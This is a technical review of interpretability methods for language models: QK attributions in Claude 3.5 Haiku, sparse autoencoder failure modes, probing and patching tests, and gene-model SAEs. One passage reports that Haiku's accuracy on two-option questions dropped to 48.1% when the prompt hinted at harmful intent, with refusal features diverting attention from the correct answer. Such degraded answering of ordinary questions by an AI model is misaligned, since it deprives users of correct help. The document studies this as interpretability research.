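|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cats chase dogs" | −1 | 2 | 95% | +1.8 |
| "dogs chase cats" | 2 | −1 | 5% | −1.8 |

Both prompts contain the same features at the same strengths, but the "noun after the verb" feature is active on the same token as the dogs feature in one sentence and the cats feature in the other. Summing the feature codes over tokens would erase this difference.

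A graph with frozen attention would have an edge of +1.9 from the dogs feature on the first prompt and −1.9 from the cats feature on the second. The two features for place in the sentence determine the answer, but they would have no edges to the output because they act only through the attention pattern. The basic attribution score does better because its gradient passes through the softmax. It gives "noun after the verb" a score of +0.36 on the first prompt, but removing the feature would lower the metric by 0.89. The score is too low because the softmax is nearly flat when one token already has 95% of the attention.

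The passive sentence is harder to explain. A language model computes the activation at each token from that token and earlier ones, so the opening "cats" has the same activation, and the same key, in "cats chase dogs" and "cats are chased by dogs". If the query is also the same, the score for "cats" is −1 in both sentences. The head can still attend to "cats" in the passive sentence if "dogs" has an even lower score when it comes after "by". If "dogs" scored −4, the attention to "cats" would be 95%, compared with 5% in the active sentence. Breaking down the score for "cats" would not explain this change.

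Attention doesn't hold relational information of its own, because a layer computes its attention scores from the activations at that layer. Heads can sometimes distinguish tokens by position instead of by a feature, because many models use rotary embeddings, which make $W_{QK}$ depend on the distance between two tokens. A head in these models could attend more to the more recent animal even if no feature, or anything else in the residual stream, indicated which animal that was.

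### Feature pairs in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) applied this expansion to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. They trained SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, expanded the attention scores of selected heads and listed the terms by size. They call the result QK attributions.

To find out which heads to examine, they also calculated how much each head contributes to each edge of an attribution graph. For a source feature $s$ and a target feature $t$ one layer later, the loading of head $h$ is

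$$z_s\, z_t\,\big(d_t^{\top} O_h V_h\, d_s\big)\,\alpha_h,$$

where $V_h$ and $O_h$ are the head's value and output matrices and $\alpha_h$ is the attention from the target's token to the source's. The features have to be in neighbouring layers because the number of possible routes through successive heads grows exponentially with the distance. Two transcoder-like alternatives also limited each route to one head but built up so much reconstruction error that error nodes dominated the graph. The drawback of using SAEs at every layer is that edges through the MLPs are no longer linear, so those attributions may hold only very close to the prompt in question.

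On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that copy the name respond to names in general and, more strongly, to names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues tested this by removing the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally" from only these heads' keys. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. This test is more specific than ordinary steering because it changes where the heads attend but not what they copy. They had to edit roughly 3 to 10% of all heads, perhaps because later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending. When they froze the other heads' attention patterns, they needed to edit fewer than half as many.

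In a variant with "Aunt Mary Sue", after the second "Aunt Mary", a query feature for "Mary" interacts with a key feature for "token after 'Mary'", while features for the name of an aunt or uncle interact with each other. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt or uncle", are weak. Separate lists of the query's and the key's features would not show these pairings.

The method also helps with antonyms. Deng and colleagues could not control these with their feature clusters and suspected that attention heads handle them. Haiku answers "grand" (big) when asked in French for the opposite of "petit" (small). A small group of heads turns features for "small" into features for "large", and features for "opposite" on the query side help direct their attention. When Kamath and colleagues inhibited the "opposite" features, the model began to suggest synonyms such as "faible". Inhibiting features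 for adjectives on the key side had a weaker effect. A feature therefore does represent the relation type, but it works by changing attention, which a frozen graph leaves out.

The closest case to shared features comes from asking Haiku whether a banana is yellow or red. It correctly answers "Yes" for yellow and "No" for red. In both attribution graphs, the step that judges the statement receives input from much the same features on "banana", and the differences between those inputs do not explain the opposite answers. However, the edges run through different attention heads. Yellow on the query side and banana on the key side raise the attention score in what Kamath and colleagues call concordance heads and lower it in discordance heads, while red does the reverse. Strengthening one red feature and weakening one yellow feature in these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

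The same heads appear to check sums. Given "18+5=23", a feature for numbers that go up in fives interacts with the feature for 5, and the concordance heads attend more. Replacing 5 with 6 reverses the signs. The researchers found no clear evidence in either case that the model first works out the right answer and then compares it with the one given. The banana prompts also differ in a word, which makes them easier to tell apart than prompts that swap roles.

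Most of these results come from single prompts. In November 2025, Anthropic published preliminary results from a larger test. Haiku answered all 129 two-option questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when a preceding statement suggested that the user meant to do harm with the answer. According to the QK attributions, features for harm on the key side interact with features for refusal on the query side and reduce attention to the correct option. Steering against one refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%. The experiment is good evidence that QK attributions can identify a feature that matters across many contrast pairs, although here too the prompts in each pair differ by an added sentence.

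Kamath and colleagues describe the approach as "somewhat brute force". It explains scores one token at a time and cannot automatically find cases like the passive sentence above, where a head attends to one word because another scored badly. Reconstruction errors also interfere. In the multiple-choice example, the heads find the right option through "correct answer" features, which the team checked partly by moving these features to a different option's keys. But the team could not fully trace how the model had computed the features, because error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens. They would like to study entity binding next.

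### Relations in a head's weights

An attention head's weights can encode a relation that has no feature of its own. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) describe a head in Haiku that attends to places that do not belong, in their paper on *HeadVis*, a tool for exploring attention heads. They wrote 185 sentences claiming that five cities are in one country when one is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country's name more strongly to the foreign city than to any other city.

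The weights explain this behaviour. After subtracting averages, the head's query for a country had a mean cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and +0.01 with the keys of cities in other countries. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities have a similarity of +0.17, so the head's matrices reverse the sign. The head would still respond to whether a city and country match even if a dictionary had perfect features for Madrid, Spain and Zambia but none for "is a city in".

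Individual attributions do not always reveal such rules. Another head links the two tokens that make up a year, such as "1" and "776". Its QK attributions pair a feature for "1" with another for the three digits that follow, which suggests that the head works for every year from 1000 to 1999. Luger and colleagues tested all these years and found that the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

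The relevant feature may also be at an uninformative token. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head that picks out foreign places attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a", where an earlier head had written features for Zambia. When the researchers changed "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08, while the median for 51 other African countries was 0.27. A study of role swaps that looked only at the two nouns could miss such a feature.

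Prompts with different features can also use the same head in the same way, the reverse of the case where prompts share features. A third head helps answer multiple-choice questions, classify sentiment and continue dialogues, and each task has its own set of features. Features for different kinds of relevant content are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix maps them close together.

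### Features trained on queries and keys

An SAE trained on the residual stream has to reconstruct everything in an activation, whether or not any attention head uses it. Researchers have therefore tried training dictionaries on the attention computation directly. *Decomposing the QK circuit with bilinear sparse dictionary* points out that even queries and keys contain much that barely affects the attention pattern, because most variation in attention scores is among low scores that the softmax reduces to almost zero. Its method reconstructs only the dimensions that most affect the pattern, using one sparse dictionary for queries and another for keys.

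A November 2026 project applies a similar idea to the whole of GPT-2. In a post on the forum LessWrong, nuppal (2026), in *Tracing Feature Circuits*, describes replacing each layer with three kinds of transcoder, for the QK circuit, the values and the MLP. The aim is to choose a behaviour of GPT-2 and trace the features that produce it. The QK part has separate query and key transcoders, which take the normalised residual stream as input and activate about 10 to 20 features per token, usually more in later layers. Every head has its own decoder vectors for these features. For head $h$, the reconstructed score between a query token $t$ and a key token $s$ is

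$$\hat S_{h,t,s} = \frac{\hat q_{t,h}\cdot \hat k_{s,h}}{8}, \qquad \hat q_{t,h} = b^Q_h + \sum_i a^Q_{t,i}\,u^Q_{i,h}, \qquad \hat k_{s,h} = b^K_h + \sum_j a^K_{s,j}\,u^K_{j,h}.$$

Here $a$ stands for feature activations, $u$ for decoder vectors and $b$ for constants, and 8 is the square root of the head dimension, 64. Multiplying out gives one term per pair of features, as before, weighted by $u^Q_{i,h}\cdot u^K_{j,h}/8$.

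Such a dictionary could have an advantage on role assignment. If "noun after the verb" makes up a tiny part of the residual stream but a large part of a head's key, learning it would reduce a key transcoder's training loss much more than an ordinary SAE's. A good average fit to the attention patterns would not establish this advantage, since prompts that depend on who did what to whom may be a small part of the training text. One could test for it by replacing the attention scores with their reconstructions on role-swapped prompts and checking whether the model still gives its original answer to each.

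Tools for this kind of analysis are becoming public. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, can generate graphs for Qwen3-1.7B in which sparse units replace the attention layers and transcoders replace the MLPs. For each attention unit, the site lists the pairs of query and key features that contribute most.

### One direction, different choices

Attention may also depend on a representation that is the same for both prompts. *Shared Relations, Specific Choices* (Shu, 2026) studied sentences such as "Lina is red and Niko is blue", followed by a question about one of the two. It examined directions in the activations of GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B instead of SAE features.

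Let $a$ be +1 or −1 according to Lina's colour, $b$ the same for Niko, and $r$ +1 if the question is about Lina and −1 if it is about Niko. The combinations of these values give eight prompts. Shu took activations from a middle layer, at the token just before the final one, and split them into parts that vary with $a$, $b$, $r$ and their products. The part that varies with $ab$ depends on whether the two colours match. It is the same for "Lina is red and Niko is blue" as for "Lina is blue and Niko is red", because $ab$ is −1 in both, so it behaves like a feature shared by a contrast pair.

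This match component depended little on which person the question named. The portion common to both questions accounted for 94% of its squared length in GPT-2, 87% in Qwen and 82% in Llama. A single direction fitted on one set of names captured 80 to 89% of the component for new names.

How can something that is identical on both prompts help the model choose between them? Let $m$ be the logit of one colour minus that of the other, and let $G$ be the average margin in favour of the correct answer on the four prompts where the colours differ. Shu adds $\epsilon\,ab\,v$ to the activation, where $v$ is the match component's direction. On those four prompts the edit is always $-\epsilon v$. If $\kappa$ is the gradient of $m$ along $v$, the effect on $G$ is

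$$\frac{\partial G}{\partial \epsilon} = -\frac14\sum_{a\neq b} a\,r\,\kappa(a,b,r).$$

If $\kappa$ is the same on all four prompts, the edit moves $m$ equally on each. This helps the correct answer on the two prompts where one colour is correct and hurts it on the other two, so the effects sum to zero. But if $\kappa$ is +2 when the first colour is correct and −2 when the second is, the edit lowers the correct answer's margin by $2\epsilon$ every time. A shared direction can therefore affect selection, to first order, only if the sensitivity of later layers to it differs in size or sign between prompts. The earlier example with $m = zs$ works the same way.

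The measured effect was positive in Qwen (+0.0052), negative in Llama (−0.0074) and indistinguishable from zero in GPT-2. If the linear estimate holds, doubling the match component would change the average margin by less than 0.01 logits, because $v$ has the same length as that component. The result is clear evidence that the sign of the effect depends on later processing, but it gives little reason to think that the component does much to determine the answer.

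The sign also changed within Qwen. The same vector, at the same strength, raised $G$ by 0.0030 on prompts with the answers "orange" and "purple", and lowered it by 0.0022 on prompts that required a mapping to "red" or "blue". In Llama it raised $G$ on both sets. The two sets used different answer words, so the metric changed along with the context, and either change could have caused the reversal.

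To see which later components transmit the effect, Shu held selected late attention layers and MLPs at their unedited outputs. In Llama, paths through those attention layers alone contributed −0.0127, and paths through both attention and MLPs contributed +0.0060, cancelling nearly half of that. In Qwen, paths that avoided both groups contributed as much as the attention paths. Late attention is thus important in both models. But because these clamps fix a layer's entire output, they cannot separate a change in where the final token attends from a change in what it copies, a distinction that QK attributions address.

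### How many pairs, and which features?

With 15 active features on each token, a single attention score has 225 feature pairs. A 20-token prompt has 210 combinations of a token with itself or an earlier one, and GPT-2 has 144 heads, which makes about 6.8 million pairs in total. Head loadings reduce this number by identifying which heads matter for a given edge. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) used training to make GPT-2's attention sparse, which reduced the token combinations needed to account for 90% of the attribution by a factor of 16.1 and the heads by a factor of 3.4.

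Other methods look for structure among the pairs. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the space that queries and keys share into a few low-dimensional components, including some for binding. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) turns interactions into readable rules, for instance that a certain output feature is more likely when one feature is followed later by another.

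Liu and Deng read feature pairs from the weights, without using individual prompts, by computing a simulated attention weight for each head between every two features in a dictionary. With 32,768 features, that is more than a billion entries per head. The simulation also applies the softmax across all features in the dictionary, whereas the model applies it across the tokens of one prompt. Many large entries may have no function. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) explains that superposition can give two features a large weight even if they never interact on real text. Restricting the analysis to features that are active together on a prompt removes these cases.

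Reconstruction error is a bigger problem for pairs than for single features, because both the query and the key can contain it. If a head takes one number from the query and one from the key, and the features account for 90% of each, the feature pairs account for only 81% of the score. If the dictionary in the cats and dogs example had no feature for "noun after the verb", the head would still attend correctly, but the decisive term would pair a known query feature with the error at "dogs". The analysis would identify the right head and token but not the relation.

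Two findings suggest that pairs matter for role assignment. The small retrieval model described earlier finds its answers by matching an address in the question with one in the text, and in the anchoring study, connections between components recovered more of the effect than the components did. But none of the work on QK attributions described here compares prompts that differ only in who did what to whom. Kamath and colleagues' editing technique would suit such a comparison. On "cats chase dogs", a researcher could swap the sentence-position features in the keys of "cats" and "dogs" while leaving the values unchanged. If the answer changed from "dogs" to "cats", the model must be using those features to choose where to attend.

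## How can one tell whether the model, the dictionary or the attribution lacks the information?

If two contrasting prompts share the same features, the model may not distinguish them, the dictionary may omit the difference, or the attribution method may miss it. A better attribution score or a larger dictionary can help only if the model's activations contain the difference. The retrieval model described earlier, whose SAE had no clean features for addresses, is close to an example of a gap in the dictionary. Attribution graphs with frozen attention patterns are an example of a gap in the attribution method.

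### A sequence of tests

A researcher can first test the model's behaviour by asking it which animals are running away after "cats chase dogs", "dogs chase cats" and their passive versions, using many pairs of animals. If the answers follow the roles, the model distinguishes the prompts, so its activations must differ at one or more tokens in every layer. If they don't, the model may lack the information, or it may have it but not use it for this question.

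Probes can help to locate the information. The researcher trains a probe to predict which animal is chasing, separately on the activation, the feature code, the reconstruction and the error, and tests each on new animals. The data should include passive sentences, to separate roles from word order. If a linear probe on the activation has direction $w$, the difference in its score between the two prompts splits exactly into

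$$w\cdot\Delta x = w\cdot\Delta\hat{x} + w\cdot\Delta\varepsilon.$$

If most of the signal in a probe trained on the full activation comes from the autoencoder's reconstruction error, the features omit most of what the probe reads. If a separate probe trained on the error succeeds, that is weaker evidence of an omission, because the error and the feature code both derive from the same activation and can contain the same information.

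A model may encode information that a linear probe fails to find. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a non-linear probe that recovered syntactic structure more accurately than comparable linear ones. A researcher should therefore try non-linear probes before concluding that the model lacks the relation.

Patching then tests whether the difference matters to the output. On "dogs chase cats", the researcher replaces the activation at one token in three ways and records the change in the metric:

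- $T$ is the change from copying the whole activation from "cats chase dogs".
- $F$ is the change from copying only the reconstruction and keeping the original error.
- $E$ is the change from copying only the error and keeping the original reconstruction.

For a linear metric, $T = F + E$, and the sum of the features' contrastive attribution scores estimates $F$. Suppose $T$ is 1.6. If $F$ is 0.1 and $E$ is 1.5, the dictionary has missed nearly all of the information behind the effect. If $F$ is 1.5 but the scores add up to 0.2, the attribution method has missed most of the features' effect. If $F + E$ is far from $T$, the two parts interact and the test cannot divide the effect between them.

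| Do the answers follow the roles? | Probes | Patching | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | All fail, including non-linear ones | No effect | The model does not represent the roles |
| No | Activation probe succeeds | No effect | The model represents the roles but does not use them here |
| Yes | Activation probe succeeds, code probe fails | Error changes the answer | The dictionary omits the roles |
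| Yes | Activation and code probes succeed | Features change the answer, but their scores are wrong | The attribution misses the roles |
| Yes | Activation and code probes succeed | Features change the answer, and their scores are right | Nothing is missing, but comparing feature sets hid differences in strength |
| Yes | All fail at this token | No effect at this token | The difference is at another token |

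Real results can fall between these rows. For example, a code probe might succeed even though only the error changes the answer, which would mean the features contain a trace of the relation too weak to affect the model. The whole sequence also needs repeating at other layers and with SAEs of other widths and random seeds.

### Why a successful probe is not enough

The earlier results on truth and sentiment probes showed that a model does not necessarily use the information a probe reads from its activations. The probe may also detect something correlated with the property rather than the property itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a probe for parts of speech that relies on word frequency.

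A powerful probe can also memorise its training examples. Hewitt and Liang control for this by giving each word a random label and testing how well the probe learns those labels. But accuracy can be a poor guide even with this control. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) reviews results from Voita and Titov in which a probe scored 97.5% on a real task and 91.9% on the random one. The difference was much clearer in description length, the amount of data needed to encode the labels with the probe's help, which was 85 kilobits for the real task and 470 for the random one.

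Probing for role assignment has a further problem, because the words of a sentence already determine the roles. *Before the Choice* (2026) points out that a deterministic model's hidden states contain no information absent from its complete input. A strong enough probe with access to every token could therefore compute who is chasing whom even if the model had not. Running the same probe on the input embeddings gives a baseline, and any improvement over it in later layers is evidence that the model has computed part of the role assignment.

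A probe can be almost perfectly accurate without providing a useful way to control the model's behaviour. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a probe on BAGEL, a model for text and images, that scored at least 0.999 at every layer. Neither intervening on one direction nor removing a larger subspace had a selective effect on spatial tasks. In another model, Chameleon-7B, the probe was also accurate, and intervening on one direction did have a selective effect.

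The gap can be just as large in models of gene expression. *Do single-cell foundation models need 512 dimensions for one number?* (Zhang, Yang and Li, 2026) summarised each cell by three numbers, which mainly reflected how many genes the measurement had detected. A linear probe recovered this summary from the activations of the paper's Transformer with an $R^2$ of 0.87. But swapping the summary between cells along the probe's directions transferred only 0.23% of the difference in output, less than swapping a random three-dimensional subspace did.

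### Gene regulation as a possible gap in the model

Geneformer and scGPT are Transformers trained on about 30 million cells each, with genes in place of words. A transcription factor is a protein that turns other genes, its targets, up or down. Co-expression, the tendency of two genes to be active together, is symmetric, so it doesn't show which gene regulates which. Features for groups of co-expressed genes could therefore omit this direction, much as features for cats, dogs and chasing omit which animal chases the other.

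In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained TopK SAEs on every layer of Geneformer and scGPT. The Geneformer SAEs had 4,608 features per layer, with 32 active at each gene. Of the 82,525 Geneformer features in use, 52% matched a known group of genes in at least one of five biological databases, compared with 31% for scGPT. Kendiukhov also removed 50 of the best-annotated Geneformer features one at a time. The median feature affected predictions for the genes in its annotation 2.36 times as much as predictions for other genes.

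The test of regulation compared normal cells with cells in which experimenters had suppressed a single gene. Suppression changed at least one Geneformer feature for 92 of 100 genes, and 2.5 features on average. The 100 genes included 48 transcription factors, and the responding features matched the known targets of only three. The abstract's conclusion covers both models, but Kendiukhov ran this test only on Geneformer.

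One explanation for the low number of matching factors was that the SAE's training data, which came from a single leukaemia cell line, had too little variety. Kendiukhov therefore trained another SAE on an equal mixture of that line and cells from immune tissue, kidney and lung. The number of matching factors rose only from three to five. Kendiukhov concluded that the limitation is in Geneformer's representations, not in the SAE or its training data.

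The control does not justify that conclusion. It addresses a shortage of tissue types, but both SAEs were trained on unperturbed cells, so neither was likely to learn features for the effects of suppressing a transcription factor. They also had the same width and the same number of active features. The original SAE failed to reconstruct 18% of the variance at the tested layer, and Kendiukhov did not examine this error. Kendiukhov also did not train a probe on the raw activations, the step that would show whether the information was missing from the model or only from the dictionary.

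The change from three factors to five is also hard to interpret. None of the original three was among the later five. Random draws of three and then five factors from the 48 would have no factor in common 71% of the time. The matches could therefore be noise, and if they are, the comparison provides little evidence about the training data either way. The test may also have missed real matches, because it compared only each feature's top 20 genes with a database that Kendiukhov acknowledges is incomplete.

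Even a positive result would have been ambiguous, because the model's input from cells with a suppressed gene already contained the downstream changes. A feature could respond to lower expression of the target genes without the model having learned what regulates them. A better test would be to delete a transcription factor from the input of a normal cell and check whether the activations change more at its targets than at comparable genes. The choice of comparison genes matters, because Zhang and colleagues found that gene frequency, expression level and the number of visible genes explained a quarter to a half of the effect of such deletions in trained models.

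The finding of rich biological features also needs a control. Zhang and colleagues found that random directions matched biological databases at least as often as trained SAE features did, and that fewer than 5% of SAE features reappeared when they retrained the SAE.

Other evidence supports the view that the model lacks the information. Zhang and colleagues split attention into a general part, each gene's tendency to give or receive it, and a part specific to each pair of genes. The general part identified 715 known regulator–target pairs fairly well, while the pair-specific part performed close to chance. They also reproduced 80% of the variation that remained in their Transformer's predictions after accounting for simple averages, using one constant per gene and three numbers per cell. Two separately trained copies of the model matched each other only slightly better than this approximation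 matched the model. Specific regulatory knowledge can therefore be only a small part of what such a model reliably computes, though Geneformer might differ.

### Features that depend on the random seed

A dictionary can lack a feature by chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random initial weights. They matched features across each pair to maximise the average cosine similarity, once using encoder vectors and once using decoder vectors. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with about 32,000 features each on Pythia-160M shared 42% of them, and two with about 131,000 each on Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

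Adding more runs reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched features had clear meanings, so failing to find a feature for a relation in one SAE is weak evidence that the model does not represent that relation. If such a feature had a 30% chance of appearing in each of five independent runs, it would be absent from all five 17% of the time.

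SAEs trained with a penalty on their activations were more stable across seeds than TopK SAEs, and larger dictionaries were less stable than smaller ones. The set of features shared by "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" may therefore change with the seed, so researchers should report how much the overlap varies.

### Absorption and hedging

Some failures result from the training objective. Feature absorption occurs when one concept always implies another, as the word "short" implies starting with S. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) explains that an SAE can then add the general feature's direction to the specific feature's decoder vector and turn the general feature off. This lets the SAE reconstruct the activation equally well with one active feature instead of two.

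In an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, one feature was active on most words starting with S but not on "short", where a feature for that specific word was active instead. The "short" feature's alignment with a probe for the letter S was about a fifth of the general feature's, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount in the probe's direction. Removing the component in that direction from the "short" feature eliminated most of its effect on spelling. This pattern, called absorption, occurred in every SAE tested and was more common in wider and sparser ones. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives absorption from the conditions that an optimal sparse dictionary must satisfy, so better training on the same objective should not remove it.

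Absorption can make an SAE represent two prompts more differently than the model does. If an SAE absorbed a feature for plural nouns into its feature for dogs, "cats" would activate the plural feature but "dogs" would not. A researcher might wrongly conclude that the model treats only "cats" as plural, and attribution for the "dogs" prompt would credit any effect of the plural to the dogs feature.

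Hedging is more likely to create false overlap. It occurs when an SAE is too narrow to give two correlated concepts their own features, and so mixes part of one into the feature for the other. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) demonstrated this with an SAE that had only one feature. Concept 1 appeared in 25% of inputs, and concept 2 appeared only in a fifth of those inputs. The learned feature contained about a quarter as much of concept 2 as of concept 1.

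This is close to what the reconstruction loss alone would predict. Ignoring biases, the best single direction is the leading eigenvector of the matrix of second moments,

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.25&0.05\\0.05&0.05\end{pmatrix},$$

which contains 0.236 as much of concept 2 as of concept 1. If the encoder uses the same direction, the feature's activation is 0.97 for concept 1 alone and 1.20 for both together. Suppose that concept 1 is "animal" and concept 2 is "animal being chased". The mixed feature would be active on cats and dogs in both sentences, and the roles would appear only as a modest difference in strength.

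Hedging decreases as the SAE gets wider, but every tested SAE showed some, even at 65,536 features. Absorption increases with width, so changing the dictionary's size tends to reduce one problem and worsen the other.

### Matching features that never activate

An SAE can have a decoder direction for a concept but no feature that activates when the concept is present. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) studied SAEs for a small artificial model that represented 22 known concepts well. In a poor SAE, the feature whose decoder direction best matched the concept never activated on it for 17 of the 22 concepts (77%). In a good SAE, this happened for two concepts (9%).

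According to the abstract, the 77% applies to matches that passed a similarity threshold of 0.90, but only one of the 17 did. When Bal retrained the poor SAE with more reproducible settings, three of the 18 matches that passed the threshold were inactive. In a test on GPT-2 with a lower threshold of 0.5, one of seven matches was inactive.

Both failures in the good SAE came from concepts that the artificial model stored as opposite directions on one line. The SAE learned a single feature for the line. Feature activations cannot be negative, so this feature activated for only one of the two concepts. The similarity measure ignored the sign and so counted both concepts as recovered.

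If a language model stored "larger" and "smaller" this way, a feature for "larger" would get no attribution on text about something smaller, just as a plural feature gets none on a singular noun. Its decoder direction could still work for steering. In Bal's experiments, steering backwards along such directions strongly and selectively produced the opposite concept, although removing the feature had no effect.

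### Massive activations

The features that seem most important can be the least reproducible. In the middle layers of many language models, a few coordinates take extremely large values, so a single direction accounts for most of the variance in the activations. Delisle and Tan (2026) found that this direction's share of the variance ranged from 70% to 99.9% across ten models in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*.

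An SAE can reconstruct this direction with one feature that points along it, or with several that point partly along it and whose other components cancel out. A TopK SAE has no penalty on large activations, so training doesn't favor the simpler solution, and each run produces a different combination. Removing one of these features disturbs the cancellation and does a lot of damage, so the feature ranks as important. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run. Across the five worst-affected models, only 19 to 27 of 50 randomly chosen features would have had no match.

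Massive activations occur on prompts of all kinds, so these features could easily raise the overlap between two prompts that have little else in common. They can also hide what the dictionary omits. If the dominant direction holds a share $w_1$ of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

$$\text{unexplained share of the rest} \approx \frac{\text{unexplained share of the total}}{1-w_1}.$$

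For Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

Delisle and Tan reduce the instability between seeds by removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back to the reconstruction. In affected models, this raised the share of top-50 features that recur in another run from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Across the whole dictionary, the share remained at 44–68%, so massive activations explain only part of the instability.

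### Near-ties at the cutoff

Li also measured how much of the change in a TopK SAE's code comes from features that cross the cutoff. When removing an earlier feature changed which features were selected, crossings accounted for 73 to 84% of the squared change in activations at the next layer. In a ReLU SAE, where activations rise gradually from zero, they accounted for only 5%.

Near-ties also make attribution graphs look less similar than they are. Li rewrote the graph from one training run in terms of the features from another. The rewritten graph reproduced 85% of the original's squared size when it could use all of the second run's features, but 47% when it could use only the active ones. Restoring the tenth of inactive features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of that drop, compared with 11% for a random tenth.

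For a contrast pair, researchers can record the encoder scores before selection to check whether a feature missing from one prompt's code fell just below the cutoff.

### Do larger dictionaries find a stable set of features?

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that the variation between dictionaries is compatible with there being a definite set of features to find. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most $K$ directions from a fixed set of $M$, and that the directions are distinct enough for the activation to determine which are present. They call the resulting features atomic.

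If the features also occur in sufficiently varied combinations, the set is essentially unique. No other dictionary can describe all the activations exactly with fewer than $K$ active features, and any smaller dictionary needs at least $2K$ for some inputs. Peng and colleagues prove that a well-trained SAE with fewer than $M$ features approximately recovers the most common atoms in its training data, if its sparsity is suitable. A larger SAE recovers these and some rarer ones. Dictionaries of different sizes, or trained on different data, should therefore find different but overlapping parts of the same set.

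The tests used SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features, trained on two models that turn a text into a single vector. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 features had matches in every larger SAE. Pairs of SAEs trained on different kinds of text shared 26 to 59% of their features, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis. The theory also predicts that general features replaced by more specific ones should return in large enough dictionaries. In three hierarchies, covering word prefixes, geography and species, SAEs with at least 65,000 features recovered every level best. In some cases, a general feature disappeared at middle sizes and returned at larger ones.

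The results are compatible with Paulo and Belrose's finding that larger dictionaries are less stable. A core containing 70% of 4,096 features has about 2,900 features, which is about 2% of a dictionary with 131,072. Two large dictionaries could share this core and still differ in most of their features. The experiments are good evidence for a stable core in embedding models, but they did not test activations at individual tokens, which most attribution work relies on.

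The theory is less reassuring about role assignment. An SAE should learn common features first, so it may need a very large dictionary to capture the unusual role assignments discussed earlier. Peng and colleagues also note that no dictionary can separate two features that always occur together. In active sentences, for example, whoever is mentioned first also does the chasing.

Many of the features a larger dictionary adds may also have little effect on the output. Sarkar and Deka (2026) compared SAEs of different widths on one layer of Gemma-2-2B in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*. When the width increased 64-fold, from 16,384 to 1,048,576 features, the number of features that were ever appreciably active grew 15.6-fold, but the number with an attribution score above a fixed threshold grew only 4.35-fold, from 328 to 1,427. The threshold may exaggerate this gap, because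 a feature that scores above it can split into several weaker ones that each score below it.

Overlap between feature sets is therefore a poor way to judge whether a larger dictionary has filled a gap, since the new features may change the overlap without affecting the answer. The patching test is more direct, because $F$ should approach $T$ as the SAE grows if a wider dictionary solves the problem.

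## Which other methods recover relations that shared feature sets miss?

If the difference between two prompts remains in the reconstruction error even with a wider dictionary, a researcher can attribute the output to something other than ordinary SAE features. The alternatives below differ in what they attribute the output to, how much data, labelling and computation they need, and whether they have separated contrast pairs that an ordinary SAE does not.

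### Features of the difference

A sparse shift autoencoder learns its features from pairs of texts. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, subtract the activation on one text from the activation on another and train the autoencoder to rebuild the difference:

$$s = W_e(\Delta x - b_d) + b_e, \qquad \widehat{\Delta x} = W_d\,s + b_d.$$

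Training minimises the squared error while keeping the average of $\|s\|_1$ below a fixed limit. For example, "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame" each express five concepts, but only three change, so $s$ needs only three non-zero entries. Any two texts from a dataset can form a pair, without labels.

This addresses the problem of identical feature codes. In the earlier numerical example, the roles appeared only as a small reconstruction error of $\pm0.1u$. Subtraction removes everything the two prompts share and leaves $\Delta x = 0.2u$, which comes entirely from the difference in roles. The encoder also has no ReLU, so an entry of $s$ can be negative and one unit can represent a change in either direction.

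Joshi and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the learned units match the true concepts except for their order and scale. The concepts must combine linearly, there can be no more changing concepts than dimensions, and no two concepts may always change together. The observed changes must also span the space of all possible changes. A dataset of only role swaps breaks this last condition, because one animal starts chasing whenever another stops, so the changes always sum to zero. The proof would not cover such a dataset, though the method might still learn something useful from it.

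The experiments used Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M, with contrasts such as language, gender, sycophancy and refusal. The score was the average correlation between each concept and its best-matching unit. With two correlated concepts, the shift autoencoder scored 0.90 on Gemma, against 0.58 for a public SAE and 0.77 for a linear probe. Its advantage over the SAE was smaller when only the language changed (0.91 against 0.86). For refusal, the two scored almost the same (0.62 against 0.61), while the probe scored 0.90.

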